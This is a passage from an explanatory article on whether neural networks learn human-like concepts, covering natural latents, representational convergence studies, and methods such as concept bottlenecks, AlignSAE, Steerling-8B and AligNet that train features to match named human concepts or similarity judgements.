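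Wentworth treats this as an empirical claim that needs testing. In an early experiment, he generated a random network of linked variables and compared two distant regions of 110 variables each. Between 3 and 10 numbers captured the information one region gave about the other. This supports the claim that a short summary can capture what is relevant about a system from far away, but it can't show that people use such summaries, since nobody has concepts for parts of a random network.

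The claim about people also looks weakest for some of the concepts that matter most to an auditor. One reader of Wentworth's post objected that a concept can only be natural if it depends mainly on the thing it describes, rather than on its users' history. "Tree" plausibly meets that condition, but "justice" is less likely to, because it probably owes a lot to the social instincts that humans happened to evolve. Another reader described traditional Polynesian navigators, who track their progress by imagining how a reference island moves relative to the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought the island was an emergency refuge, and the navigators had just as much trouble with maps drawn from above, even though both groups had the same kind of brain and were trying to do the same thing.

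Wentworth replied that minds don't all have to use the same abstractions. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but they could learn it from a few examples if it ever snowed. His argument requires the possible abstractions to be roughly discrete, so that there isn't a second concept almost identical to snow that a learner could acquire by mistake.

Chan and colleagues point out, however, that two systems could draw on the same pool of natural abstractions and pick mostly different ones. They consider the evidence from artificial networks mixed. Image networks often develop similar circuits, but Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found in 2023 that networks could learn different representations of the same mathematical task, even with the same architecture and the same order of training data.

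### What natural latents guarantee

Wentworth's later work asks when one mind can be certain that another has its concept. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with hidden variables, called latents, and these may be completely different. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation: for someone who knows Λ, X₁ contains no further information about X₂. In symbols,

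P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

The second is redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

for some functions f₁ and f₂. Temperature is the standard example. Either of two separate chunks of gas at equilibrium is enough to measure it, and for someone who knows the temperature, the details of one chunk reveal nothing about the other.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation. To satisfy mediation, Bob's latent must contain everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, and this includes Alice's latent because it can be read off either observation. No other kind of latent comes with this guarantee, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent. Either satisfies mediation trivially, and Alice's latent is a function of each only if it is redundant.

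The conditions are hard to meet. Suppose the observations are two flips of a coin with an unknown bias. The bias satisfies mediation, because nothing else connects the flips, but it can't be determined from a single flip. No other latent is an exact natural latent for two single flips either. If each observation is instead a batch of 1,000 flips, both batches give nearly the same estimate of the bias, and an approximate version of the theorem applies. Wentworth and Lorell apply it to a simpler quantity, whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. Before any flips, there is one bit of uncertainty about this. Someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty left, and by the same theorem, so does someone who knows any other latent that fully explains why the batches resemble each other.

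If a human concept is a natural latent, then a network that predicts the same observations and fully explains the connection between them must contain the information in that concept. But the network's latent may mix that information with much else, so that no single neuron or direction captures it. There is also no guarantee that people can understand the network's other latents. And the result assumes that people and the network make the same predictions, which is false wherever the network predicts better than people can.

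### How researchers measure convergence

The theorem doesn't show how far real networks agree. The best-known measurements come from Huh and colleagues, who proposed in 2024 that as networks become more capable, their activations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things, because it treats photographs and sentences as different shadows of the same world.

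A vision model and a language model have different neurons, so researchers can't compare their activations directly. Huh and colleagues compared which items lie close together in each model. They gave images to the vision models and the matching captions to the language models, found each item's ten nearest neighbours inside each model, and counted how many neighbours matched. If a photograph of a lighthouse shares three of its ten neighbours with its caption, its overlap is 0.3. With 1,024 items, two unrelated models would average 10/1,023, or about 0.01. This measure is local, while global measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare the similarities between all pairs of items. Both kinds of score were higher for more capable language models.

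In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the analysis on 204 pairs of models and found two ways in which larger models get higher similarity scores without being more alike. The first is through width, the number of neurons. When a model has many neurons and the test has few items, chance resemblances raise the score. For two tables of random numbers, each with n items and d neurons, CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, it would be 0.5 for 1,024 neurons and 0.89 for 8,192. Real activations vary along fewer independent directions than random numbers do, so the inflation is smaller, but it still grows with width.

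Depth also inflates the scores. Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they try every layer of one model against every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing two 12-layer models this way gives 144 chances of a high score by luck, and comparing two 48-layer models gives 2,304.

To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that the captions no longer belonged to their images. They then recalculated the whole score, including the search for the best layers, and repeated this many times to see what chance alone produces. If chance exceeds a threshold τ only 5% of the time, the calibrated version of a score s is

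(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below the threshold. A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if τ is 0.5, but 0.56 if τ is only 0.1.

After calibration, most of the global trend disappeared. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The local trend survived, with the correlation for neighbour overlap staying near 0.85. This means that the overlap rises steadily with ability, though it could still be small. However, Gröger and colleagues found no agreement on the distances between nearby items after calibration. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks come to agree on which things are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They describe this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

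Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the calibration can make the global trend vanish because of how it treats the search for the best layers. For the LLaMA family of language models, calibrating the best match changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed middle or final layers instead, the calibrated trend kept its original direction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

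Koepke and colleagues found that neighbour overlap collapses on larger test sets. This is partly because counting a fixed number of neighbours becomes a much finer test as the set grows. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 items, but the closest 0.01% of 100,000. The overlap stays fairly stable if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the test set. So two networks may well both place a lighthouse near other buildings on the coast, but differ in which lighthouse they place closest to it.

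*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that some of the measured agreement may come from spurious correlations, and that similar activations aren't enough to show that two networks represent the same thing. A better test would examine what the networks use their activations for.

### Whether they agree with people

Networks could converge completely on one another and still disagree with people. Most vision models already make the same mistake of picking the cat rather than the starfish as the odd one out. Networks can share quirks because they have similar training methods and overlapping data. The image and caption test compares the activations of two networks, and it involves people only indirectly, because they wrote the captions.

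*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) compared vision models with people directly, using human answers to odd-one-out questions about images. A model's size and architecture had little effect on how well it agreed with people, while its training data and objective mattered far more. Models did well when the deciding concept was food or animals, but badly when it was something like royalty or sport. The paper concluded that scaling alone was unlikely to give networks human-like concepts. The study covered the vision models of 2022, but it is still a reason not to treat the Platonic results as evidence of agreement with people, since larger models can become more like each other without becoming more like people.

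Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed comparison for language models in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They digitised three classic psychology studies from the 1970s, in which people had sorted 1,049 items into 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, and rated how typical each item was. They then analysed the activations of more than 40 models, ranging from 300 million to 72 billion parameters.

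Shani and colleagues grouped each model's activations into as many clusters as there were human categories, then measured how well the clusters matched those categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was about 0.45 for the models' input layers and 0.55 for their best layers. Size hardly mattered. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as high as or higher than models a hundred times larger. Even Word2Vec and GloVe, early systems that give each word one fixed list of numbers, did about as well as modern models. In the one model whose training the researchers followed, 80% of the final agreement appeared in the first 10% of training. Models that learn which words occur together seem to pick up broad human categories easily.

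The models were much worse at typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. If a model's activations reflected this, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most of the models that generate text, the correlation between closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.15, and for BERT it was only 0.38. The layers that separated the categories best were worse at typicality than the input layers. This is evidence against a match by similarity, but the test measured only the distance between an item and the name of its category, and a model could represent typicality in another way.

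Shani and colleagues explain the difference as a trade-off between compression and meaning. They score a set of categories by

L = complexity + β × distortion,

where a lower score is better and β sets the relative weight of the two terms. Complexity is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is. Eight items in two equal groups have a complexity of 1 bit, while eight items in eight separate groups have a complexity of 3. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's activation and the centre of its group, so it is zero if every item has its own group. The models' clusters always scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories because these are more useful for flexible reasoning.

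I would put less weight on this part.

The clustering method picks groups to reduce distances in the model's activations, so it should beat human categories on distortion almost automatically. Shani and colleagues also found no relationship between a model's score on this measure and its performance on a standard knowledge test. The weaker conclusion, that models share people's broad categories but not the gradations within them, doesn't depend on the trade-off.

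The two studies suggest that whether to impose human concepts depends on the concept. A language model probably needs little help to tell birds from furniture. But if an inspector also needs what the model treats as a typical bird to match what a person would, neither study suggests that a larger model will do so.

### Clearer features or stranger ones

Chris Olah, one of the founders of the field, has conjectured that the match improves with ability and then gets worse. Hubinger (2019) describes this view in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, but stresses that it is his own interpretation of what Olah believes. On this account, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use muddled versions. As models approach human ability, their concepts become crisp and familiar. Beyond that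 point, Olah expects the concepts to stay crisp but become "quite alien".

His evidence was that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image network. Language models may not follow the same curve. *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* reports an exchange in which Neel Nanda doubted that they have the confusing middle stage, since single-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones. One possible answer from the discussion of that post is that tiny models are easy to understand because they do so little. The dip might reappear if researchers measured how much of a model's ability they could explain. Cammarata's retraining of InceptionV1 also suggests that an improvement in interpretability between two generations of models may owe more to their architecture than to their ability.

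The last part of the conjecture matters most for human concepts and has the least evidence. It also conflicts with the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least in Chan and colleagues' version, in which any general-purpose mind can in principle learn every natural abstraction. On that view, an advanced AI's concepts might be new to us but wouldn't be fundamentally alien, unless they contained more detail than a human brain can handle. Chess grandmasters have learned ideas from AlphaZero, which is encouraging, although they were among the best players in the world.

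Hewitt and colleagues discuss a more optimistic view, which they call automatic convergence. Its supporters accept that people and machines have different concepts today, but expect scale to close the gap. Language models have gone from barely producing a coherent paragraph to writing good poetry and code. Supporters see this as a sign that the models' overlap with human understanding will keep growing.

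Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap only seemed to narrow because machines were catching up with people. They expect it to widen again when machines surpass people, because those machines can do things that people don't know how to do. They also expect adversarial examples to persist. These are inputs with small changes that seem meaningless to a person but make a network fail badly. Nobody can yet explain why one meaningless word in a prompt sometimes changes a model's answer completely.

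The argument from superhuman ability isn't conclusive. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic without having any concepts that people lack, and a chess program can win by searching further ahead with familiar ideas. Even if superhuman systems do form new concepts, both sides could be right, because the number of human concepts in a model can rise while their proportion falls. Suppose a model has 100 concepts, 60 of which people share, and its successor has 300, 90 of which people share. The successor has more human concepts, as the optimists predict, but the proportion has fallen from 60% to 30%. An operator who wants to find and adjust a particular human concept would be better off with the successor, but an auditor who wants to check everything the model might be using would be worse off.

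## Training features to carry named human concepts

Instead of relying on ordinary training to produce a feature for a particular human concept, engineers can collect examples labelled with the concept and train a feature to be active on them. Some methods train these features in a separate network attached to a finished model, which stays unchanged. A labelled feature in an attached network shows an inspector what information the model's activations contain, but the model may never use that information. Other methods build the labelled features into the model from the start, so that it uses them to make its predictions.

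### The concept bottleneck

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck in 2020 for networks that sort inputs into classes, such as species of bird. The first part of the network estimates the probability that each concept on a fixed list, such as a hooked beak or a white belly, is present in the image. The second part predicts the species from those estimates alone. In the simplest version, the second part multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds the results, so one can see how much the hooked beak counted towards "hawk".

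Training requires two kinds of label for every image, the concepts and the species, and has a loss for each:

loss = prediction loss + λ × concept loss.

Cross-entropy is a common choice for both the concept loss and the prediction loss. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. If the bird's beak is hooked, an estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and an estimate of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. The concept loss ties each feature to its name. With the prediction loss alone, training could make the feature labelled "hooked beak" carry any information that helped to identify the species.

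Someone has to list every concept the task requires and label the images with them. If the list omits wing shape, the part of the model that predicts the species has no proper access to it. In 2024, Aya Ismail and colleagues adapted the bottleneck to generative models and added a second channel for information the list doesn't cover, with a penalty for duplicating the named concepts. Ismail later led the design of Steerling-8B, a language model that applies the same idea at a much larger scale.

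### Six named slots beside 100,000 free features

In an SAE, unlike in a bottleneck, training determines the features. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches by reserving a few places in an SAE's dictionary for concepts chosen beforehand.

They first trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on biographies of 1,000 invented people and on questions about them. They then froze the model's parameters and attached an SAE with 100,006 features. They left 100,000 of these free to represent anything and assigned each of the other six, called slots, to one kind of fact: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer or work city. The SAE reads GPT-2's activation at the last token of a question, just before the model starts to answer. Its loss has the usual terms for reconstruction and sparsity, plus three more.

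The binding loss trains the right slot to be the strongest of the six. Softmax converts the slots' strengths into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each strength and dividing each result by their sum. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural log of the right slot's probability. If a question is about someone's university, and the university slot has strength 3 while the others have 0, the university slot's probability is e³/(e³ + 5), or 0.80, and the loss is 0.22. If all six slots are equally strong, its probability is 1/6 and the loss is 1.79.

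The decorrelation loss penalises the model when a slot and a free feature rise and fall together. Without this loss, some free features could carry the same information as the slot, and switching the slot off would remove only one copy of it.

The value loss requires each slot to help predict the answer. A small extra network has to predict the answer's first token from a single number, the strength of the right slot. That strength must therefore carry information about which university the person attended, as well as showing that the question is about universities. The data contained 341 universities in no natural order, so the strength would have to work as a code. This conflicts with Marconato and colleagues' requirement that a feature should rise steadily with its concept, because a strength of 4 might not mean that the question is more about universities than a strength of 3 would.

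Yang and colleagues argue that imposing all of this from the start can make the slots unstable. They therefore trained their SAE for 50 passes through the data mainly to reconstruct activations, and then for 100 passes with the extra losses. They compare this to how companies train language models, first on general text and then on examples of the desired behaviour.

The researchers repeated the procedure for each of GPT-2's 12 layers and measured how often the right slot was the strongest, which would happen 17% of the time by chance. They trained the SAE on two wordings of each question and tested it on two others. For example, the training data included "Where did X go to college?" but not the question about X's alma mater.

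| | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Right slot strongest, familiar wordings | 23% | 100% |
| Right slot strongest, new wordings | 17% | 91% |
| Reconstruction error | 0.00007 | 0.07 |

The layer 6 result on new wordings is good evidence that the slots respond to the kind of fact rather than to particular words. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure at layer 0 to early layers dealing mostly with individual words. The choice of token probably also contributed, because the last token of each question is a question mark, and its activation at layer 0 contains little information about the preceding text.

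However, the test doesn't show whether the university slot stays off when the text is about cooking. Every question was about one of the six kinds of fact, and the strongest slot counted as the SAE's choice even if it was only weakly active.

Yang and colleagues also report that an ordinary SAE spreads each of the six concepts over hundreds or thousands of features, while AlignSAE typically uses about one. This comparison is less informative than it seems, because their measure counts every feature active on questions about universities, including any that respond to names or question marks, and weights each by its strength. One very strong slot would bring the number close to 1 even if free features still carried the same information. Training with the binding loss favors such slots, since raising the university slot from 3 to 5 in the example above cuts the loss from 0.22 to 0.03.

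GPT-2 learned to answer these questions before the slots existed, so the binding results show that the kind of fact can be read from its activations. Testing whether GPT-2 also relies on that information requires changing a slot and checking whether the answer changes. Yang and colleagues did this at layer 6, and the answer changed in up to 85% of attempts.

### Replacing the weakest features

AlignSAE leaves the free features as training forms them. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues first asked which of an SAE's features are worth keeping. They examined an SAE with 65,536 features for CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions.

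The researchers gave each feature two scores, one for interpretability and one for steerability. The interpretability score measures how well an automated tool can match the feature's activity to a concept on a list. To measure steerability, the researchers gave a plain white image to a model that answers questions about pictures, set the feature to a fixed strength, and asked the model for one word describing the image. The score is high if that word is close in meaning to the feature's label. A feature labelled "dishwasher" produced the word "dishwasher", but one labelled "rubble" produced "shadow".

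Only 19% of the features scored above average for both interpretability and steerability, and Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that most SAE features are of little direct use. Using the average as the cutoff makes this result look worse than it is. About 39% of features were above average for interpretability and 44% for steerability, so the scores would overlap in about 17% of features even if they were unrelated. The actual overlap is only slightly higher, so a clear label is a poor guide to whether a feature controls the output.

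The SAE also lacked features for many concepts. It covered 96% of a list of 1,197 basic visual concepts, but only 73% and 55% of two larger lists based on ImageNet, the photo collection the researchers had trained it on. An SAE can have far more features than a list has concepts and still lack a feature for some of them.

The CB-SAE method deletes the features with the lowest combined scores and freezes the rest. It then trains a small concept bottleneck alongside them, whose features represent concepts that the user wants but the remaining dictionary lacks. The training aims to restore the reconstruction accuracy lost in the deletions, match the new features to their labels, and make them steerable. On average, interpretability scores rose by 32% and steerability scores by 14.5%.

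The labels come from CLIP's predictions about what each image contains, so the user only has to supply a list of words. But the feature for "butterfly net" then learns whatever CLIP classifies as a butterfly net, including its mistakes. The tool behind the interpretability score also relies on a model trained on images and text, so a mistake common to both models would not lower the score.

Another way to save labour is to label very few examples. Sparse Concept Anchoring needs labels for under 0.1% of examples per concept. During training, it pulls the activations of the labelled examples towards a direction chosen in advance, while the network learns its own arrangement of the other concepts. It uses much less supervision than AlignSAE but interferes more with the network, because it shapes the network's own activations.

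### A list of concepts for a whole language model

The most ambitious attempt to build human concepts into a language model is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers who try to explain a finished model are looking for a structure that training never required. They define a concept as something the model computes with, such as a direction, paired with a card for people to read that gives a label, a one-sentence description and some typical words. Training has to make the two correspond.

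A bird classifier needs a list of concepts about birds, but a general language model needs a list that covers almost everything people write about. Madsen and colleagues found existing lists too narrow or limited to single words, so they built Atlas, a system that derives a list from documents.

Atlas began with 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, and divided them into 44 million short passages. Mistral Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters, wrote 10 to 15 tags for each passage. The tags for a passage about the odds of finding a rare Pokémon in a video game included "shiny-mechanics", "how-to" and "neutral". The model produced about 14 million different tags, many of which meant nearly the same thing.

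Guide Labs then grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would end up together. Mistral scored the clusters for coherence, and about 17,000 failed. It then wrote a label and a description for each of the rest. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts. Guide Labs added 126 labels from separate lists, about 80 of them for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for matters relevant to AI alignment. This brought the total to 33,732.

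Finally, Guide Labs trained a smaller model to recognise these concepts and used it to label about 11 billion passages. The labels became less accurate at each step. Mistral rated how strongly each tag or concept was present in its passage on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means "weakly present" and 3 "moderately present". The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts derived from them 3.50, and the smaller model's labels for new passages 2.94. People who rated small samples gave scores about 0.4 higher than Mistral's. Even so, many of the labels from which Steerling learned its concepts must describe a minor aspect of the passage.

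The list of concepts also reflects the documents' topics. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, and technology and the social sciences for 15% each. An auditor might care most about concepts such as deception, but only 8 of the 33,732 labels come from the list concerned with alignment. Other labels may also be relevant to alignment.

### Who judged the concepts understandable

At one point the paper calls the labels "human-assigned", but Mistral wrote the labels and tags, decided which clusters were coherent and rated the results. Madsen and colleagues recognise the danger that a language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster and then rate the name favourably, so they ran a study with people.

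They sampled 100 concepts from different subject areas. For each one, they listed the words that were unusually common in passages labelled with it, measured by

lift = P(word | concept) / P(word).

For example, if "umpire" makes up 0.2% of the words in passages about baseball and 0.001% of words overall, its lift is 200. Nine people who saw only these lists of words made up a name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 whether its words formed a recognisable concept. Of the ratings, 55% were 4 or 5, 27% were 3, and 17% were 1 or 2.

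Eight people then rated how well names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. Mistral's names averaged 3.98, and names that other participants had written averaged 3.50. Names belonging to related but different concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers had chosen them. When a participant compared one of Mistral's names with one written by a person, Mistral's scored higher 62% of the time, counting ties as half.

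This is good evidence that Mistral can name a list of related words about as well as people can. It is much weaker evidence that people understand the concepts in Atlas. The 34 concepts make up 0.1% of Atlas, and nearly half of the ratings people gave the words in the earlier stage were borderline or worse. Naming a list of words is also easier than applying a concept. To check a label, an inspector would need to read a new passage and decide whether the concept was present, and nobody in the study had to do that. The study didn't involve Steerling's features, so it can't show whether they match their names.

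### Known concepts, discovered concepts and a residual

Most of Steerling is a fairly conventional language model with 32 layers, except that it learns to fill in hidden tokens within blocks of 64 instead of always predicting the next one. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token it might produce, and a higher score makes a token more likely. Guide Labs inserted its concept module just before this final step. The module rewrites the last layer's activation h as a sum of three parts:

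h = k + u + ε.

The known part k is a weighted sum of directions, one for each of the 33,732 concepts from Atlas, with weights between 0 and 1. The discovered part u is a similar sum over another 101,196 concepts, which the model learns without labels, so people must interpret them after training, as with the features of an SAE. The residual ε is whatever remains. In the later stages of training, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts contribute at each token, which keeps the list of active concepts short enough to read.

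The score for a token is the dot product of h with a list of weights W for that token. Because a dot product can be taken one part at a time, the score splits in the same way:

score = k·W + u·W + ε·W.

In an invented example with activations of only three numbers, let h be (2.4, 0.3, 1.0) and let the weights for the word "pitcher" be (2, −1, 1). The score is 4.8 − 0.3 + 1.0 = 5.5. Suppose the module finds two known concepts and one discovered concept:

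| Part | Strength | Direction | Strength × direction | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball (known) | 0.9 | (2, 0, 0) | (1.8, 0, 0) | 3.6 |
| Injury (known) | 0.5 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | −0.5 |
| Number 71,204 (discovered) | 0.4 | (1, 0, 2) | (0.4, 0, 0.8) | 1.6 |
| Residual | | | (0.2, −0.2, 0.2) | 0.8 |
| Total | | | (2.4, 0.3, 1.0) | 5.5 |

The baseball concept contributed most to making "pitcher" likely, and the injury concept made it slightly less likely. These contributions always add up exactly to the word's score, whereas an SAE only approximates an activation.

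The residual makes this total exact by definition, so the exactness doesn't show that the module works. If the module failed completely and gave every concept a strength of zero, the residual would equal h and contribute 5.5, and the total would still be exact. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, drew Steerling's operations as a diagram and concluded that Steerling is "a residual model". Barbiero had given feedback on the Steerling paper and so isn't a fully independent critic, but the point follows from the equation.

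Steerling is therefore not a bottleneck in Koh and colleagues' original sense, where the prediction has to pass through the listed concepts. Its module only sorts h into parts with and without labels, and all of h still reaches the output. Guide Labs tried a smaller model without the residual, but it was clearly worse at predicting text.

The residual's share of the score therefore matters. Madsen and colleagues add up the absolute contributions of the known and discovered parts and divide by the total for all three parts. In the example, the known part contributes 3.6 − 0.5 = 3.1, so the result is (3.1 + 1.6) / (3.1 + 1.6 + 0.8), or 85%. Steerling's average was 88% before it learned to follow instructions and 89% afterwards. However, this measure gives discovered concepts the same weight as known ones. The known part alone accounts for 56% in the example, and the overall figure would be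 just as high if nearly all of the combined contribution came from discovered concepts.

The breakdown also covers only the last step of the computation. It shows that baseball added 3.6 to the score for "pitcher", but not why baseball had a strength of 0.9. That strength depends on the 32 layers before the module, which have no labels and which Madsen and colleagues don't claim to have made understandable. Smith's argument about tacit representation allows that a model's goal could exist only in the way those layers work together. The module might then show some of the goal's effects without any concept standing for the goal.

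### Four losses

The module only provides places for concepts. Four losses, which had equal weight during the main training run, determine what goes into them:

loss = language loss + concept loss + reconstruction loss + independence loss.

The language loss is the cross-entropy for the hidden tokens that the model has to fill in.

The concept loss compares the strengths of the known concepts with the labels from Atlas. The labels apply to whole passages, while the module assigns strengths to individual tokens. Madsen and colleagues therefore treat the strengths as probabilities and calculate the chance that a concept appears at least once among a passage's hidden tokens. If baseball has strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 on three of them, this is

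1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.86.

The model needs to detect a concept confidently at only one token in a passage, so it can learn where the concept belongs without position labels. The loss treats any unlabeled concept as absent, even though Atlas records only the concepts it finds and never confirms that the others are missing.

Steerling's low concept loss on new text, 0.002, is by itself weak evidence that it detects the right concepts. The loss is an average over all 33,732 concepts, almost all of which are absent from any given passage. If a typical passage has ten labels, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 10/33,732 would have a loss of about 0.003.

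The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to supply what the known ones leave out. It computes the known part from the correct labels, subtracts it from h, and penalises the squared distance between the remainder and u. This resembles the reconstruction term of an SAE. A closer match leaves less for the residual. The loss updates only the discovered concepts, so training can't make the match easier by changing the rest of the model.

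The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and discovered parts. In the example, if concept 71,204 were active whenever baseball was, its contribution of 1.6 might be due to baseball, and the breakdown would understate how much baseball mattered. The penalty covers only linear relationships, so the two parts could still be related in nonlinear ways. The loss rose sharply over the last third of the main training run, a sign that the two parts had begun to overlap.

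### Teacher forcing

The language loss can work against the labels, because it rewards any change in the known concepts that improves the model's predictions, including one that makes "baseball" carry information about something else. Koh and colleagues prevented this by giving the part of the network that makes the prediction the correct concept labels during training, instead of the network's own estimates. But that part is then never trained on estimates, which are all it will have when people use the model.

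Guide Labs compromised by using teacher forcing. With probability α, training replaces the model's estimate of the known part with the version that the correct labels would give. At the start α is 1, so the final step uses only correct labels. It falls to 0.5 by the middle of the main training run, then to 0 during a shorter second stage. By the end of that stage, the model relies entirely on its own estimates. The discovered part follows a similar schedule, but its replacement is the remainder from the reconstruction loss.

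A comparison on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters suggests that the schedule for α matters a lot. For each known concept, the researchers found the tokens whose scores its direction raises most, and asked Mistral to rate from 1 to 5 how well they matched the concept's label. When α stayed at 0.5, the average rating reached about 3.7. When α fell to 0 during the main run, the rating stalled near 2.6, although the model predicted text equally well. Both versions had the same labels and losses, so having labels isn't enough to make features match them. It also matters how often the rest of the model works with the correct ones.

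Steerling scored 3.77 after the second stage. On Mistral's scale, 3 means that the tokens partly represent the concept and 4 means that they mostly do. No loss in the main training run directly rewarded this match, so the score is better evidence than the concept loss. In Guide Labs' smaller models, the rating rose mainly with the amount of training text. But the rating measures only which words a feature promotes, not when the feature is active. A feature labelled "baseball" could raise the scores of "pitcher" and "inning" as it should, and still be active in passages about cricket.

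## Fitting a network's similarities to human judgements

Features can be matched to human concepts by similarity, without the list of concepts and many labels that matching by name requires. People judge which things are more alike, and training then adjusts a network's activations until they agree with those judgements. The best-developed example is AligNet, which Muttenthaler and colleagues published in *Nature* in November 2025. They designed it to correct the faulty hierarchy they had found in vision models.

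### From odd-one-out choices to a training signal

The human judgements come from the odd-one-out task. Lampinen and Greff give an easy example with a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, where people and models both pick the cake. To get a network's answer, researchers calculate the dot product of its activations for each pair of images. The pair with the highest dot product counts as the most similar, and the third image is the odd one out. Random guessing would agree with people a third of the time.

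Muttenthaler and colleagues use softmax to convert the three dot products into probabilities, because the choice alone doesn't show how close the decision was. If tapir and sheep have a dot product of 3, tapir and cake 1, and sheep and cake 0, then the cake has an 84% chance of being the odd one out, the sheep 11% and the tapir 4%.

The public THINGS dataset contains 4.7 million human choices of this kind but covers only 1,854 images, one for each type of object. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained networks on it directly, they overfitted and usually became worse at learning new categories. Even on THINGS, these networks matched human choices less well than networks trained with AligNet.

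AligNet avoids this by first building a teacher, a network that imitates human choices. The teacher starts as SigLIP-So400m, a large model trained on images with captions. Muttenthaler and colleagues leave its parameters alone and learn only a linear adjustment to its activations,

x′ = Wx + b,

where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. Training fits the resulting probabilities to estimates of how people would divide over each choice. A penalty keeps W close to a simple rescaling, so that the adjustment doesn't destroy what the model already knows about closely related things. The adjustment raised the model's agreement with people on THINGS from 44% to 62%, where disagreement among people puts the ceiling at about 67%.

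Muttenthaler and colleagues then used the teacher in place of human judges. They ran it on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million photographs and clustered the photographs by their adjusted activations. They drew 10 million sets of three images, two from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each set.

Finally, they trained other vision models, the students, to reproduce those probabilities, a procedure known as distillation. The loss for one set of images is

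loss = Σ p log(p/q) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where p stands for the teacher's three probabilities, q for the student's, θ for the student's parameters and θ₀ for their values before this training. If the teacher gives the cake 0.8 and the other two images 0.1 each, while the student gives all three 1/3, the first term is 0.46. It falls to zero when the two agree exactly. The second term discourages the student from moving far from what it had already learned.

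No step in this procedure specifies a concept. Nobody checked the 10 million sets by hand, so the student models learn the teacher model's mistakes about human judgement as well as what it gets right.

### The Levels dataset

To test the result, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new judgements from 473 people. The resulting dataset, Levels, has three kinds of question. Coarse-grained questions show three images from different categories, fine-grained questions show three from the same category, and class-boundary questions show two from one category and one from another. Five people answered each question, and a model's accuracy is how often it agrees with the majority.

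The coarse-grained questions test the upper part of the hierarchy, where the models had been weakest. Across the seven students, accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 57.4% before training and from 65.7% to 68.6% afterwards. The table shows three of the students and a control whose teacher was not adjusted towards human judgements.

| Model | Original training | Before | Control | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
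| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| SigLIP | Photographs with captions | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |
| DINOv2 | Photographs alone | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |

The control shows that the human judgements matter. Copying the teacher that had not been adjusted to them helped ViT-B a good deal but made DINOv2 worse, and neither model came close to its AligNet version. An earlier odd-one-out study found that making vision models larger does little to bring them closer to people. AligNet brought models of different sizes and quite different training histories to almost the same level of agreement with people.

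All seven students ended above the human agreement of 61.92%, but they may still have had more to learn. Human agreement is how often one person gives the same answer as the majority of the other four, and individuals are noisier than majorities. Suppose there are only two plausible answers and each person gives the more popular one 70% of the time. One person would agree with the majority of four others about 61% of the time, counting ties as half. A model that always gave the popular answer would agree with the majority of five people 84% of the time. An accuracy of 68% can therefore be above human agreement and still well short of a perfect account of what people in general think.

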